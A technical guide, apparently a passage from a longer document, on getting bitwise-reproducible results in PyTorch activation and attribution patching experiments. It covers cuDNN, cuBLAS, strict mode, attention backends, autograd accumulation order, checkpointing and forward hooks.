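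Changing the number of workers can still change the results of random preprocessing. Each worker has a different seed, and moving from two workers to four can assign an example to a different worker. Plain text prompts without random preprocessing are unaffected.

### Two cuDNN settings with similar names

NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which runs convolutions, has a benchmarking feature that times several algorithms for each new input size and uses the fastest for the rest of the process. Timings are noisy, so the next run may use a different algorithm, even on the same machine. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` turns the feature off.

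The algorithm that cuDNN then selects may be nondeterministic. A second setting, `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True`, restricts cuDNN to deterministic algorithms. Image experiments need both settings, because with only the second, timing differences could still make cuDNN switch between deterministic algorithms that round differently. GPT-2 has no convolutions, so neither setting affects the patching experiment.

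### What strict mode covers

The broadest setting is `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, or strict mode for short. Its reference page, PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, lists 25 cases in which strict mode switches to a deterministic algorithm, including convolutions, cumulative sums on a GPU and the gradient of the embedding layer. The page lists another 21 cases in which PyTorch has no deterministic algorithm and raises an error.

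Some of these errors are likely to come up when a researcher analyzes activations. `histc` (a histogram), `bincount` with weights, and `median` with indices all stop the program, but only when they run on GPU tensors, so the researcher can often copy the data to the CPU and do the calculation there.

The lists change over time. An older edition of PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists cumulative sums on a GPU as raising an error, while the current edition lists a deterministic version. The current pages are also inconsistent with each other. PyTorch's reproducibility notes give `index_add_` on a GPU as their example of an error, but the reference page lists `index_add` among the operations with a deterministic version. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, a guide to its TAO training toolkit, relies on that deterministic version, so the example in the notes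 is probably out of date.

Since version 2.10, PyTorch has also applied strict mode to `torch.compile()`, which translates a model into custom kernels. The compiler normally times different kernels and settings on the GPU and keeps the fastest. In strict mode, it skips this timing where the choice could change the numerical results. For reductions, whose results are very sensitive to these settings, it uses fixed rules of thumb instead.

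Strict mode has several gaps:

- It doesn't control every kernel written outside PyTorch. Some of TAO's image models use a custom attention kernel whose backward pass contains atomic adds. NVIDIA had to write a replacement from standard PyTorch operations, and users must turn it on with a separate setting.
- It doesn't detect writes to overlapping memory. If four entries of a tensor share one memory cell and an operation writes 1, 2, 3 and 4 to them, the cell keeps whichever value arrives last.
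- Its coverage depends on the device. PyTorch added alerts for nondeterministic operations on Apple GPUs only in version 2.13. The same release added support for the setting to the attention kernels for AMD GPUs.

Reading uninitialised memory is a common programming mistake, and strict mode can stop it from making results differ between runs. Functions such as `torch.empty()` reserve memory without clearing it, so the new tensor contains whatever was there before. If a hook reserves space for activations from 300 prompts but stores only 299, an average over all 300 rows includes leftover data, which can differ between runs. By default, strict mode fills the memory with a known value, so the average repeats exactly, although it is still wrong. Programs that never read uninitialised memory can run faster with the filling turned off.

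### The cuBLAS variable

According to *cuBLAS*, NVIDIA's manual for its matrix library of the same name, the library gives the same bits on every run if the toolkit version, the GPU architecture and the number of cores stay the same. This guarantee holds only while a single stream, or queue of GPU work, is active. With several streams, the library may use a different implementation because of how it assigns scratch memory.

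The environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` prevents this by fixing the scratch memory. The value `:4096:8` takes about 24 MiB of GPU memory, while `:16:8` takes less but may slow the program down. A patching script that uses one stream meets NVIDIA's condition without the variable.

PyTorch's reproducibility notes for version 2.6 (source file *randomness.rst*) told GPU users to set the variable. In the older edition of its reference page, PyTorch also warned that some operations would stop with an error if the variable wasn't set. The current pages don't mention it, but NVIDIA still describes the problem with multiple streams, so setting the variable is an easy precaution.

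The timing of this setting also matters. In the forum thread *Reproducibility not possible despite following PyTorch guidelines*, a user turned on strict mode and got the cuBLAS error at an ordinary linear layer. The user first tried to set the variable without success, and another participant suggested that the script might have set it too late. Setting it on the command line, before Python started, fixed the error.

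On CPUs, Intel's math library has a strict mode that keeps results bitwise identical when the number of threads changes, but only for a few routines, such as general matrix multiplication.

### An annotated script

The script below applies these settings to a patching experiment on 300 prompts. The function `patched_run` is a placeholder for the experiment's code, which runs the model with hooks and returns the logit differences and patched activation.

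```python
# Start with:
# PYTHONHASHSEED=0 CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8 python patch.py

import os, random
import numpy as np
import torch
from torch.nn.attention import sdpa_kernel, SDPBackend
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader

# Stop if the launch command left out either variable.
assert os.environ.get("PYTHONHASHSEED") == "0"
assert os.environ.get("CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG") == ":4096:8"

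SEED = 42
random.seed(SEED)
np.random.seed(SEED)         # global NumPy generator only
torch.manual_seed(SEED)      # CPU and GPU

torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False      # no timing contests
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)    # errors, not warnings

def seed_worker(worker_id):
    s = torch.initial_seed() % 2**32        # NumPy needs a seed below 2**32
    np.random.seed(s)
    random.seed(s)

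g = torch.Generator()
g.manual_seed(SEED)
loader = DataLoader(prompts, batch_size=10,  # 300 prompts, equal batches
                    shuffle=True, num_workers=2,
                    worker_init_fn=seed_worker, generator=g)

# Record the environment along with the results.
print(torch.__version__, torch.version.cuda,
      torch.cuda.get_device_name())

model.eval()                                # turns dropout off
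with sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.MATH):          # one attention backend
    for batch in loader:
        ld, act = patched_run(model, batch)
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(ld.sum(), act)
```

The script doesn't set `cudnn.deterministic` because strict mode already covers it. The batch size divides 300 evenly, and the prompts should also have equal lengths, so that every batch has the same shape.

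### Attention backends in the forward and backward passes

PyTorch's function for attention, `scaled_dot_product_attention`, chooses one of four backends at runtime. The math backend uses ordinary matrix products and a softmax, the function that turns scores into weights. The other three are fused, meaning that they combine these steps in specialised kernels. PyTorch's notes of May 2026, which accompany version 2.13, describe how each backend behaves:

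| Backend | Forward | Backward by default | Backward in strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Deterministic | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Flash | Deterministic | Nondeterministic (atomic operations) | Deterministic |
| Efficient | Deterministic | Nondeterministic (may split work across keys) | Deterministic (no split) |
| cuDNN | Deterministic | Nondeterministic | Not available |

According to the notes, the math backend in the first row is deterministic provided strict mode is on. The forward column describes whether repeated runs on the same backend match, not whether different backends match each other.

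Strict mode disables the cuDNN backend even if the program computes no gradients. cuDNN 9.18 added an optional deterministic backward pass for 16-bit numbers. PyTorch 2.12 shipped with cuDNN 9.20, but PyTorch had not yet connected the option.

As a result, turning on strict mode can change the forward pass. Suppose a researcher runs prompt B without strict mode, and PyTorch selects the cuDNN backend. The researcher then turns strict mode on for the patched run because that run needs a gradient. PyTorch has to use another backend, so the logits can differ in their last bits even if the hook changes nothing. Turning strict mode on before the first run and using one backend for the whole experiment avoids this.

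The developer in the embedding thread also mentioned the option of turning on strict mode only during the backward pass. This should work for the flash and efficient backends, since both have a deterministic backward pass. It can't help if the forward pass used cuDNN, because PyTorch has no deterministic backward pass for that backend.

FlexAttention, a separate PyTorch function for custom attention patterns, had a similar problem. Its flash backend uses atomic operations in the backward pass by default. PyTorch (2026) announced a deterministic alternative in version 2.13 that fixes the order of the writes in advance. Strict mode turns it on. The developers measured an overhead of 0.2% for sequences of 32,768 tokens.

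### Why `warn_only=True` is a trap

According to the reference page, setting `warn_only=True` in strict mode makes PyTorch print a warning instead of stopping when an operation has no deterministic implementation. A long training run can then continue, and the researcher can read the warnings later, but the results may not be bitwise reproducible.

The `warn_only=True` option has a larger effect on attention. The flash and efficient backends have deterministic backward passes, but with this option PyTorch prints a single warning and runs the default nondeterministic code instead. In the patching experiment, the gradient could change from run to run even though the script calls `use_deterministic_algorithms(True, warn_only=True)`.

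NVIDIA's TAO toolkit sets `warn_only=True` by default so that existing training runs continue to work. TAO avoids the attention problem by forcing the math backend, but a script that copies only the `warn_only=True` line doesn't get that protection. Other operations in TAO can still be nondeterministic, such as the gradient of some image-resizing functions. NVIDIA acknowledges in its guide that it can't guarantee bitwise-identical results for every model, although it describes one of the guide's examples as "fully deterministic training".

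The user who had the cuBLAS error switched to `warn_only=True` when strict mode stopped at another operation. PyTorch warned that a loss function had no deterministic implementation, and the results still varied. Two runs reached 94.8% and 96.4% accuracy on the first task, and 83.8% and 81.0% on the second. The loss function may have caused the variation, but the thread doesn't establish this. With the default `warn_only=False`, the program would have stopped and the user would have had to replace the operation.

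### A published setup and its remaining gaps

Zhang and colleagues describe their setup in more detail than "PyTorch, seed 42". One function seeds Python, NumPy and PyTorch, turns off cuDNN benchmarking, and turns on deterministic cuDNN and deterministic algorithms. They fix `PYTHONHASHSEED` at launch and report using Python 3.11, PyTorch 2.1.2 and CUDA 12.1.

They use one seed, 42, for measurements on the frozen models, because those models should return the same output each time. For results that involve fitting a new component, they use seeds 0, 1 and 2, so that the reported margins reflect the variation between fits. This is sensible, since repeating a deterministic calculation with other seeds would give the same result.

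Even this description leaves two gaps. The researchers used both H100 and A100 GPUs, and NVIDIA's reproducibility guarantee for cuBLAS doesn't extend across architectures, so another lab would need to know which GPU produced each result to reproduce it bit for bit. Their appendix on determinism also doesn't mention `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`. PyTorch required this variable both before and after version 2.1.2, so they probably either set it without reporting it or ran with warnings instead of errors.

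These gaps are unlikely to affect the study's main finding. Under the harshest damage, the most active concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images on average, depending on the model, and differences in the last bits could hardly explain an effect that large.

### TensorFlow and JAX

TensorFlow has a similar switch, `tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism`. *UseDeterministicAlgorithms*, a page that matches functions across frameworks, treats it as a direct counterpart to PyTorch's strict mode. For JAX, the page names no equivalent function and suggests only a custom or partial substitute. It gives only the names of matching functions and doesn't compare what they guarantee. Switches with the same purpose can cover different operations, so a researcher who moves an experiment to another framework can't assume that the same parts will be deterministic.

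### Why a rerun is still necessary

Software can break a documented guarantee. PyTorch 2.12.1 fixed nondeterministic outputs in a test of batch invariance with flash attention on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. The fix was an update to Triton, a compiler PyTorch uses for GPU kernels, so a user could not have found the cause by checking a script's settings.

Even accurate documentation can only state the conditions for determinism, not whether a particular script meets them. A library might create its own NumPy generator, or a hook might write to overlapping memory, and PyTorch would give no warning. The researcher has to run the script twice and compare the results, including the gradients.

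The two runs should be in separate Python processes. Within one process, string hashes stay the same and cuDNN keeps the algorithm it chose for each input size. Repeating the experiment in the same process could therefore give identical bits every time without testing either source of variation.

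## How autograd orders the backward pass

Even if every kernel returns the same bits every time, the gradient can vary between runs, because autograd also adds up gradients from different operations, and the order in which it runs those operations can affect the last bits. The evidence about this order comes from PyTorch's source code, mostly version 2.6, and from its developers' explanations. Source code shows exactly what one version does, but the developers can change it in any release.

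### The graph that the forward pass records

During the forward pass, autograd creates a node for each operation that has at least one input requiring a gradient. The node stores the operation's gradient formula and the values the formula needs. For x², it stores x, because the gradient is 2x. Edges lead from the node to the nodes of the operations that produced its inputs. No operation produced the model's weights, so each weight gets a node called AccumulateGrad, which adds the finished gradient to the weight's `.grad` field.

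Autograd builds this graph from scratch on every forward pass, as PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains, so ordinary Python loops and conditions can change its shape. Each new node gets a sequence number, and these numbers increase in the order the nodes are created. According to a comment in PyTorch's *Program Listing for File function.h*, one purpose of the numbers is to "provide determinism in the engine", the part of autograd that runs the backward pass.

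### How the engine works through the graph

PyTorch (2022) published a detailed account of the engine in version 1.11, and the code of version 2.6 in PyTorch's *engine.cpp* follows the same steps:

1. The engine starts at the output and counts the edges that arrive at each node. This dependency count is the number of gradients the node needs before it can run.
2. It puts the output's node in the ready queue.
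3. It takes a node from the queue and runs its gradient formula.
4. It adds each resulting gradient to a buffer that belongs to the next node, and lowers that node's count by one.
5. When a count reaches zero, it puts that node in the ready queue. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until no work is left.

When several nodes are ready at once, the one with the highest sequence number runs first, all else being equal, according to PyTorch's *Struct Node*. The last operations of the forward pass therefore come first in the backward pass. If a gradient formula starts its own backward pass, the comparison in PyTorch's *engine.h* gives the nodes of that inner pass priority, regardless of their sequence numbers.

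When the forward pass runs in one thread on one device, this rule gives the exact reverse of the forward order. Among the nodes that have not run yet, the one with the highest sequence number always runs next. Only later operations can have used its output, and their nodes have higher numbers, so they have already run. The node has therefore received all its gradients, and no other node in the queue has a higher number.

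AccumulateGrad nodes are an exception. PyTorch's *accumulate_grad.cpp* gives them the largest possible sequence number, so each runs as soon as it is ready. This doesn't change any other gradient, because these nodes pass no gradients to other nodes. If the model uses a weight several times, the weight's node still runs only after all the contributions to its gradient have been summed.

If a researcher requests only some gradients, the engine skips the nodes it doesn't need. In the GPT-2 patching experiment, `torch.autograd.grad` requests the gradient at the output of the sixth block, so the engine works back through the final layers and the last six blocks, then stops. The nodes it runs keep their relative order.

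Unlike `torch.autograd.grad`, `backward()` adds its results to whatever the `.grad` fields already contain. Repeating an experiment in the same process without clearing these fields gives double the gradient the second time.

### One activation, three gradients

The code in PyTorch's *input_buffer.cpp* adds each gradient to a running sum in the buffer as soon as the gradient arrives. If the gradients are in bfloat16, it rounds the sum to bfloat16 after every addition, whereas a typical matrix multiplication keeps its running total in higher precision.

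Suppose an activation x feeds three operations, P, Q and R, which run in that order in the forward pass. Their gradients with respect to x are 1, 256 and −256, so the exact sum is 1. In the backward pass, the engine runs R first, then Q, then P, and computes (−256 + 256) + 1 = 1.

If R runs at the start of the forward pass instead, the model is mathematically the same because the three operations don't depend on each other, but R's gradient arrives last. The engine then computes (256 + 1) − 256. Since bfloat16 can't represent 257, the first addition gives 256 and the final sum is 0.

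Adding an operation can have the same effect. Suppose the script first copies x, and P and Q read the copy while R still reads x. The copy has its own node and buffer, where 256 + 1 rounds to 256. The copy's node then passes 256 to the buffer of x, which already contains −256, so the sum is again 0.

| Forward pass | What the engine adds | Computed | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | (−256 + 256) + 1 | 1 | 1 |
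| R, P, Q | (256 + 1) − 256 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of x, then P and Q on the copy, R on x | −256 + (256 + 1) | 0 | 1 |
| P, Q, R, then S with gradient 0.5 | ((0.5 − 256) + 256) + 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the last row, 0.5 − 256 rounds to −256, so the new operation's gradient is lost. An extra operation that doesn't contribute to the output doesn't affect the sum, because the engine never reaches its node.

Each version of the code in the table returns the same result on every run, but the results differ between versions. Tidying up a script can therefore change the gradient's bits even if the script remains deterministic, so researchers need to record the exact code along with the result.

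The forward order can also change from run to run. Suppose a metric loops over a Python set of layer names and adds up a term for each layer. Without a fixed hash seed, the loop can visit the layers in a different order in each process. The nodes then get different sequence numbers, and the gradients arrive in a different order, even on a single device.

The order in which autograd adds a tensor's gradients can affect the result only when there are at least three, because a + b and b + a round to the same number. In GPT-2, a residual-stream vector goes into layer normalisation and also directly into a later addition. If the code uses a single operation for layer normalisation, the vector receives two gradients, so their order doesn't matter. If the code writes the normalisation out as steps, the vector may go separately into a mean and a subtraction. It then receives three gradients, and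 the one from the later addition arrives first.

### Several devices, several threads

*How to read the autograd codebase*, a guide for PyTorch developers, states that this ordering ensures determinism only when the computation uses a single device. The engine has a separate queue and thread for each GPU, and it runs CPU operations on the thread that called it. Each queue orders its own work by sequence number, but the order is not coordinated across queues. If P, Q and R run on three different GPUs, their gradients can arrive in a different order from run to run, and the sum is 0 if R's gradient arrives last and 1 otherwise.

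In the forum thread *Determinism of gradient accumulation*, a user asks about a tensor that feeds some operations on a GPU and others on a CPU. The reply confirms that PyTorch doesn't force an order on the accumulation in this case. The user says this explains some divergences they had seen, but reports no controlled test. The thread is therefore weak evidence about how often the problem occurs, though the source code supports the explanation.

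According to the reply, the backward order of operations on the same device is fixed if the operations ran in the same order in the forward pass and their nodes become ready at the same time. The second condition can fail if one of the nodes has to wait for a gradient from another device.

Using two GPUs doesn't always cause the problem. If the first six blocks of a model are on one GPU and the last six on another, and only the residual stream crosses between them, the second GPU has to finish its part of the backward pass before the first can start. The risk is greater when a researcher attaches several probes or sparse autoencoders on other GPUs to the same activation and differentiates a combined score.

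The forum reply suggests a custom function that copies the tensor to each device in the forward pass and adds the returning gradients in a fixed order in the backward pass. The drawback, as the user points out, is that the programmer has to know every operation that uses the tensor.

The source code suggests that a simpler option is to run the backward pass inside `torch.autograd.set_multithreading_enabled(False)`. The engine then puts the work for all devices in one queue, so the sequence numbers apply to all of it. PyTorch also has an internal function that lists the nodes in the order they will run, but it works only with this setting. The backward pass may take longer because each device no longer has its own thread to feed it work.

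In Hogwild training, the user creates several threads that train the same weights at once, and each calls `backward()`. According to the PyTorch documentation, users should expect nondeterminism here because all the threads add to the same `.grad` fields, and race conditions could make the result invalid. In version 2.6, AccumulateGrad takes a lock before it updates a gradient, which prevents two threads from writing at once but doesn't determine which goes first.

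PyTorch's documentation recommends `torch.autograd.grad` for this situation, because it returns each thread's gradients separately and the program can add them in a fixed order. Running the forward pass in several threads is also risky. Sequence numbers restart from zero in each new thread, so they don't show which of two nodes from different threads came first.

### Nondeterminism inside a single node

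The engine controls when a node's gradient kernels start, but not the order of additions inside them. A kernel that uses atomic adds can return different bits from run to run even if the nodes run in the same order each time.

Indexing is a common example. `index_select` copies chosen rows out of a tensor, so its backward pass has to add each copy's gradient back to the row it came from. If the forward pass chose the same row 20 times, 20 gradients are added to that row. An older edition of PyTorch's strict-mode page shows an error message from differentiating `index_select` on a GPU that lists `index_add_cuda_` as the operation without a deterministic version. PyTorch's *add deterministic path for index_add_cuda*, the description of a later code change, attributes the nondeterminism to atomic adds and introduces a deterministic alternative based on `index_put`.

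The embedding layer also looks up rows by index. Prompt A in the patching experiment contains the token "to" twice, so the backward pass for a batch of ten such prompts adds up 20 gradients for one row of the embedding matrix. The kernel discussed in *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11* computes such sums.

An operation on PyTorch's list of nondeterministic operations can still be deterministic in a particular script. For example, `gather` is on the list, and a script might use it to pick the logit of the correct answer for each prompt. Each chosen logit belongs to a different prompt, so the backward pass never adds two gradients into the same cell, and the order of addition can't affect the result.

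Strict mode deals with nondeterminism inside kernels. PyTorch's current page lists individual operations and doesn't mention the order in which gradients from different devices arrive. Researchers who use several devices and still see gradients vary with strict mode on can therefore try the multithreading setting next. If the variation stops, arrival order is the likely cause.

In the patching experiment, the main risk of this kind comes from the attention backends, because the engine computes the attention gradients of six blocks.

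### Activation checkpointing

Backward passes need a lot of memory because autograd keeps values from the whole forward pass. Activation checkpointing reduces memory use by discarding the values inside a chosen segment of the model. When the backward pass reaches that segment, PyTorch recovers the values by running the segment's forward pass again.

The recomputation in checkpointing has to use the same random numbers as the forward pass. If dropout zeroes entries 3 and 7 of a vector in the forward pass but entries 2 and 9 in the recomputation, the gradient belongs to a different computation from the one that produced the output. According to PyTorch's *torch.utils.checkpoint* (2025), checkpointing prevents this by default: it saves the state of the random generators and restores it before the recomputation.

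This protection is incomplete because PyTorch saves the RNG state only for the CPU and one other device type, so random operations on a third type can produce incorrect gradients. If the segment moves tensors to a device that PyTorch couldn't identify in advance, the results aren't guaranteed to match those without checkpointing. Users can also turn the protection off with `preserve_rng_state=False` to save time, but `torch.compile` ignores this option and always preserves the state.

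If the recomputed dropout pattern differs from the original, the gradient is wrong, but a rerun may not reveal the error. With a fixed seed, each pattern can be the same in every run, so the wrong gradient repeats exactly. Evaluation mode avoids this in GPT-2 by turning dropout off.

According to PyTorch's documentation, gradients can also be silently incorrect if the segment behaves differently the second time, for example because a global variable has changed. This can also happen if a researcher attaches a patching hook inside a checkpointed segment, runs the forward pass and removes the hook before computing the gradient. The recomputation then runs without the patch. PyTorch raises no error because, by default, it compares only the shapes, number formats and devices of the recomputed tensors with those of the originals, and these all match. Keeping the hook in place until the backward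 pass has finished avoids the problem.

Checkpointing has an older, re-entrant version and a newer one that PyTorch recommends. The re-entrant version starts a second backward pass inside the first, doesn't check the recomputed tensors and doesn't support `torch.autograd.grad`. The patching script would therefore need the newer version, `use_reentrant=False`.

### Compiled graphs

When a researcher uses `torch.compile` on part of a model, the engine runs the whole backward computation of that part as a single node. The compiler determines the order of additions inside the node, and the sequence numbers of the original operations no longer apply. When compiled autograd, a separate feature, is active, the engine counts the dependencies and then hands the whole graph to the compiled version instead of using the ready queue.

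A compiled model's results can therefore differ in their last bits from those of the same model in eager mode, where PyTorch runs each operation as Python reaches it. In the example with P, Q and R, a compiler might merge the additions into one kernel that keeps the running total in float32. The sum would then be 1 in any order, while the eager version gives 0 if R runs first. The compiled gradient would be more accurate, but a bitwise comparison would still fail.

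Strict mode reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. According to PyTorch, strict mode stops the compiler from padding matrices to more convenient sizes and keeps the eager kernels for matrix products and attention. Reductions still use the compiler's own kernels, so compiled runs may not match eager ones. An experiment that compares a patched run with an unpatched one should run both in the same mode.

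### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate what activation patching would measure. The researcher runs prompt A and stores its activations, then runs prompt B and computes the gradient of the logit difference LD with respect to B's activations. For one layer and one token position, the estimated change in LD is

estimate = Σᵢ (aᵢ(A) − aᵢ(B)) · ∂LD/∂aᵢ

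where i runs over the 768 numbers in the activation and the gradient comes from the run on B. The formula treats LD as a straight line between the two activations.

Attribution patching saves a lot of computation. Prompts A and B have the same first nine tokens, so their activations can differ only at the five positions from the changed name onward. With 12 blocks, that makes 60 possible patches of the residual stream. Activation patching needs a patched forward pass for each, although a researcher can batch these. Attribution patching gets all 60 estimates from two forward passes and one backward pass.

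Any nondeterminism in that backward pass affects the estimates. When P, Q and R are on different GPUs, an entry of the gradient can be 1 in one run and 0 in the next. If the two activations differ by 0.5 in that entry, the estimate changes by 0.5. Most last-bit differences are far smaller and matter only when two patches have estimates so close that they could swap ranks. The straight-line approximation usually causes much more error, but that error is the same in every run with the same bits, so rerunning the experiment can't reveal it.

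Integrated gradients reduces the approximation error by computing the gradient at many points between the two activations and averaging:

attributionᵢ = (aᵢ(A) − aᵢ(B)) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂LD/∂aᵢ, evaluated at a(B) + (k/m)(a(A) − a(B)) for k = 1, …, m

With m = 50, the method needs 50 gradients, each of which can vary, and averaging them adds another sum. Processing the 50 points in one batch instead of one at a time can also change the bits of the result.

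The number format of the running total also affects the average. Suppose the gradient equals 1 at each of 300 points and the script adds the values one by one in bfloat16. The total stops growing at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so the average is about 0.85 instead of 1. This error is identical in every run, and keeping the total in float32 avoids it.

As m grows, the sum of the attributions from integrated gradients should approach the difference in LD between the two endpoints. Checking this can catch the error in the bfloat16 average, or a value of m that is too small. It can't establish bitwise reproducibility, since two runs with different last bits can both pass.

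Activation patching without gradients never calls the backward engine and can run in no-grad mode, in which autograd doesn't record a graph. Atomic adds in gradient kernels and the order in which gradients arrive therefore can't affect the result, but differences in the forward pass, such as a change in batch size, still can.

A researcher can also combine the two methods by ranking all 60 patches with attribution patching and then measuring the top ten with activation patching. Nondeterminism in the backward pass can then change which patches make the top ten, but not the measured effect of any patch. If the researcher saves the list, a rerun that starts from it needs only forward passes.

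## What forward hooks leave unchanged and what they alter

Activation patching does not require a backward pass, but it needs forward hooks to store and replace activations. A hook that only reads activations should leave the model's output bitwise unchanged. PyTorch's source code supports this for eager mode, and in most cases where the output does change, the hook does more than the researcher intended.

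### When a hook runs and what it receives

PyTorch users normally run a module by calling it, as in `block(x)`. The call runs any forward pre-hooks, which can change the input, then the module's `forward` function, then any forward hooks. All module hooks depend on this call, according to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, an explanation on PyTorch's developer forum. A script that calls `block.forward(x)` instead skips the hooks, and PyTorch gives no warning.

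A forward hook receives the module, a tuple of positional inputs and the output. Registering the hook with `with_kwargs=True` also gives it the inputs passed by name. If a pre-hook has changed the input, the forward hook receives the changed version. The forward hook's return value replaces the output unless it is `None`.

PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) demonstrates this with a small linear layer. Without hooks, the first number in the output is −0.5059. A pre-hook that adds 1 to the input changes it to −0.5752, and a forward hook that adds the input to the output then changes it to −1.0980. After the script removes both hooks, the number is −0.5059 again. The example prints only four decimals, so it doesn't establish that the outputs before and after are bitwise identical.

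When a module has several hooks, global hooks run first, then the module's own hooks in the order they were registered. According to the PyTorch documentation, `prepend=True` makes a hook run before the module's other hooks but still after the global ones. Each hook receives the output as the previous hook left it. In the GPT-2 experiment, a reading hook registered before the patching hook stores B's activation, while one registered afterwards stores the patched version.

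### Why a read-only hook leaves the output alone

In PyTorch's source code as of November 2024, calling a module without hooks runs `forward` directly. If there are forward hooks, PyTorch calls the same `forward` function with the same arguments, then passes the output to the hooks. The module's kernels therefore get the same numbers in the same shapes. If a hook changes nothing and returns `None`, the next module receives the same tensor as it would have without the hook. If the kernels are also deterministic, all later results match bit for bit.

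The argument covers only PyTorch's calling code, so a module could still check whether it has hooks and choose a different implementation. If a program has the uninitialised-memory bug described earlier, a hook that reserves memory can also change which leftover values the program reads. Comparing the logits with and without the hook tests for both effects.

### Edits in place

A forward hook can change a module's output even if it returns `None`. For example, a hook that runs `output.mul_(2)` doubles the output in place, so the next module receives the doubled values.

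Autograd can usually handle in-place edits made by a hook. It treats `y.mul_(2)` as if the script had computed a new tensor, y2 = 2y, and used y2 from then on (ezyang, 2026, *Autograd and Mutation*). If the hook edits only part of a tensor, such as the 768 numbers at one position, autograd adds a node called CopySlices, which applies the edit's gradient formula to that part of the gradient and passes the rest through unchanged.

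Editing a detached tensor in place is more dangerous because it can make gradients wrong. `output.detach()` returns a tensor that shares the output's memory but is not connected to the gradient graph. Suppose a module computes y = 3x with x = 1, and a hook runs `output.detach().mul_(2)`. The next module receives 6, and the true derivative with respect to x is 6, but autograd returns 3 because it did not record the doubling.

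PyTorch catches some of these errors with a version counter on each tensor, which goes up with every in-place edit. Autograd raises an error if a value it saved for the backward pass has changed since. A detached tensor shares its counter with the original, as ezyang notes, but the check covers only saved values. The exponential function saves its result, so doubling that result in place raises an error when the backward pass needs it. Multiplication by 3 doesn't save its result, so PyTorch doesn't detect the wrong gradient. PyTorch's assurance that gradients are correct if no error appears therefore doesn't hold for edits through a detached tensor.

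A hook can also edit its module's input in place. According to PyTorch's documentation, this has no effect on `forward`, which has already run. The edit can still affect the rest of the model. For example, if a hook on one of GPT-2's layer normalisations edits the input, the later addition of that same vector uses the edited values.

The remedy is to copy the output, edit the copy and return it.

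### References that later code overwrites

A hook that stores `output` or `output.detach()` keeps a reference to the original tensor's memory. If a module returns (−1, 2) and the next operation is an in-place ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the stored activation becomes (0, 2).

The model's output is unaffected, and a rerun stores the same wrong values, so comparing two runs can't reveal the error. Storing `output.detach().clone()` prevents the error because the clone has its own memory.

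### Random draws, extra operations, precision and batch size

A hook that draws random numbers from the shared generator changes every later draw. Suppose a script corrupts each prompt with random noise, and a researcher adds a hook that picks ten random activations as a control. From the second prompt on, the noise is different, although the seed is the same. Giving the hook its own generator solves this. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, recommends a stricter version, in which each draw depends only on a fixed key such as the run, the step and the repetition. For a patching study, the key could be the prompt, layer and position. The draw then stays the same even if the hooks run in a different order.

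Hooks can also add operations to the gradient graph. If a hook computes the squared length of an activation and the script adds it to the score, the activation receives another gradient, and the changed accumulation order can alter the last bits of the sum. A value that the hook only logs does not affect the gradients, but storing it undetached keeps part of the graph in memory. It is therefore better to compute logged values in no-grad mode.

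Researchers sometimes store activations at a lower precision to save space. If a float32 model produces 257 and the hook stores it in bfloat16, the stored value is 256. Patching the activation with its own stored copy then changes the run. Converting a bfloat16 activation to float32 and back doesn't change it, because float32 can represent every bfloat16 number.

Many kernels are not batch-invariant, so an activation from a prompt that ran alone may differ in its last bits from the same activation computed in a batch of ten, even when it is copied exactly. The storing run and the patched run should therefore have the same batch size and prompt length.

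### Hooks that stay registered

Registering a hook returns a handle, and the hook stays active until the script calls `handle.remove()`. In a notebook, running the same cell twice registers the hook twice. Two copies of a hook that doubles the output multiply it by four. If the hook patches in a fixed value, the second copy has no further effect, so the researcher notices the mistake only when a later run that should be unpatched produces patched logits.

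Exceptions are another common cause, because they can stop the script before it reaches the line that removes the hook. Putting that line in a `finally` block ensures that it runs.

PyTorch's global hooks are riskier because they apply to every module in the process, including those of a second model loaded for comparison. They are intended only for debugging and profiling.

### Hooks under `torch.compile`

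Early versions of `torch.compile` ignored module hooks. The documentation page *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023, last updated January 2026) describes the current support as partial. Hooks should work if the researcher installs them before compiling and doesn't change them afterwards.

By default, a compiled model doesn't check for later changes to its hooks. In an activation patching experiment, a researcher might compile GPT-2, run prompt B, register the patching hook and run B again. If the compiled program doesn't run the new hook, the two runs produce identical logits, and the patched component appears to have no effect. Every rerun gives the same false result. Conversely, a hook removed after compilation may remain in the compiled program.

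Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False` makes PyTorch check for changed hooks and recompile, at some cost in speed.

Even a read-only hook can change the bits of a compiled model's results. Hooks on some common modules cause a graph break, so PyTorch runs the affected module outside the compiled program. The compiler then can't merge that module's operations with their neighbours, which may change the rounding. In the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a user got graph-break warnings from hooks that called custom C code. Marking the hooks with `torch._dynamo.disable` seemed to work, and a reply called this probably reasonable. This makes the hooks run as ordinary Python, but it doesn't ensure that the results match those of a run without hooks bit for bit. For a study as small as the GPT-2 experiment, eager mode is simpler.

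### Asking for attention weights

Hugging Face models can return their attention weights if the user sets `output_attentions=True`. Fused attention kernels normally don't write out the full table of weights, so this setting can force the model to use a slower implementation that does, which Hugging Face calls "eager" attention. The switch can change the order of additions in every block, even though requesting the weights looks like a read-only measurement.

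TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives 0.00005 as the expected limit on the difference between the library's float32 logits and Hugging Face's when both use eager attention, and 0.0005 when both use PyTorch's `scaled_dot_product_attention`. It recommends eager attention for comparisons. A researcher who needs attention weights in any run should use the same attention implementation in every run, including those that don't return them.

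### What full backward hooks add

A full backward hook gives the researcher the gradients of a module's inputs and outputs. A module can have several inputs and several outputs, so PyTorch collects the gradients for each group at a single graph node. It creates these two nodes by passing the inputs through an identity function before `forward` and the outputs through the same function afterward.

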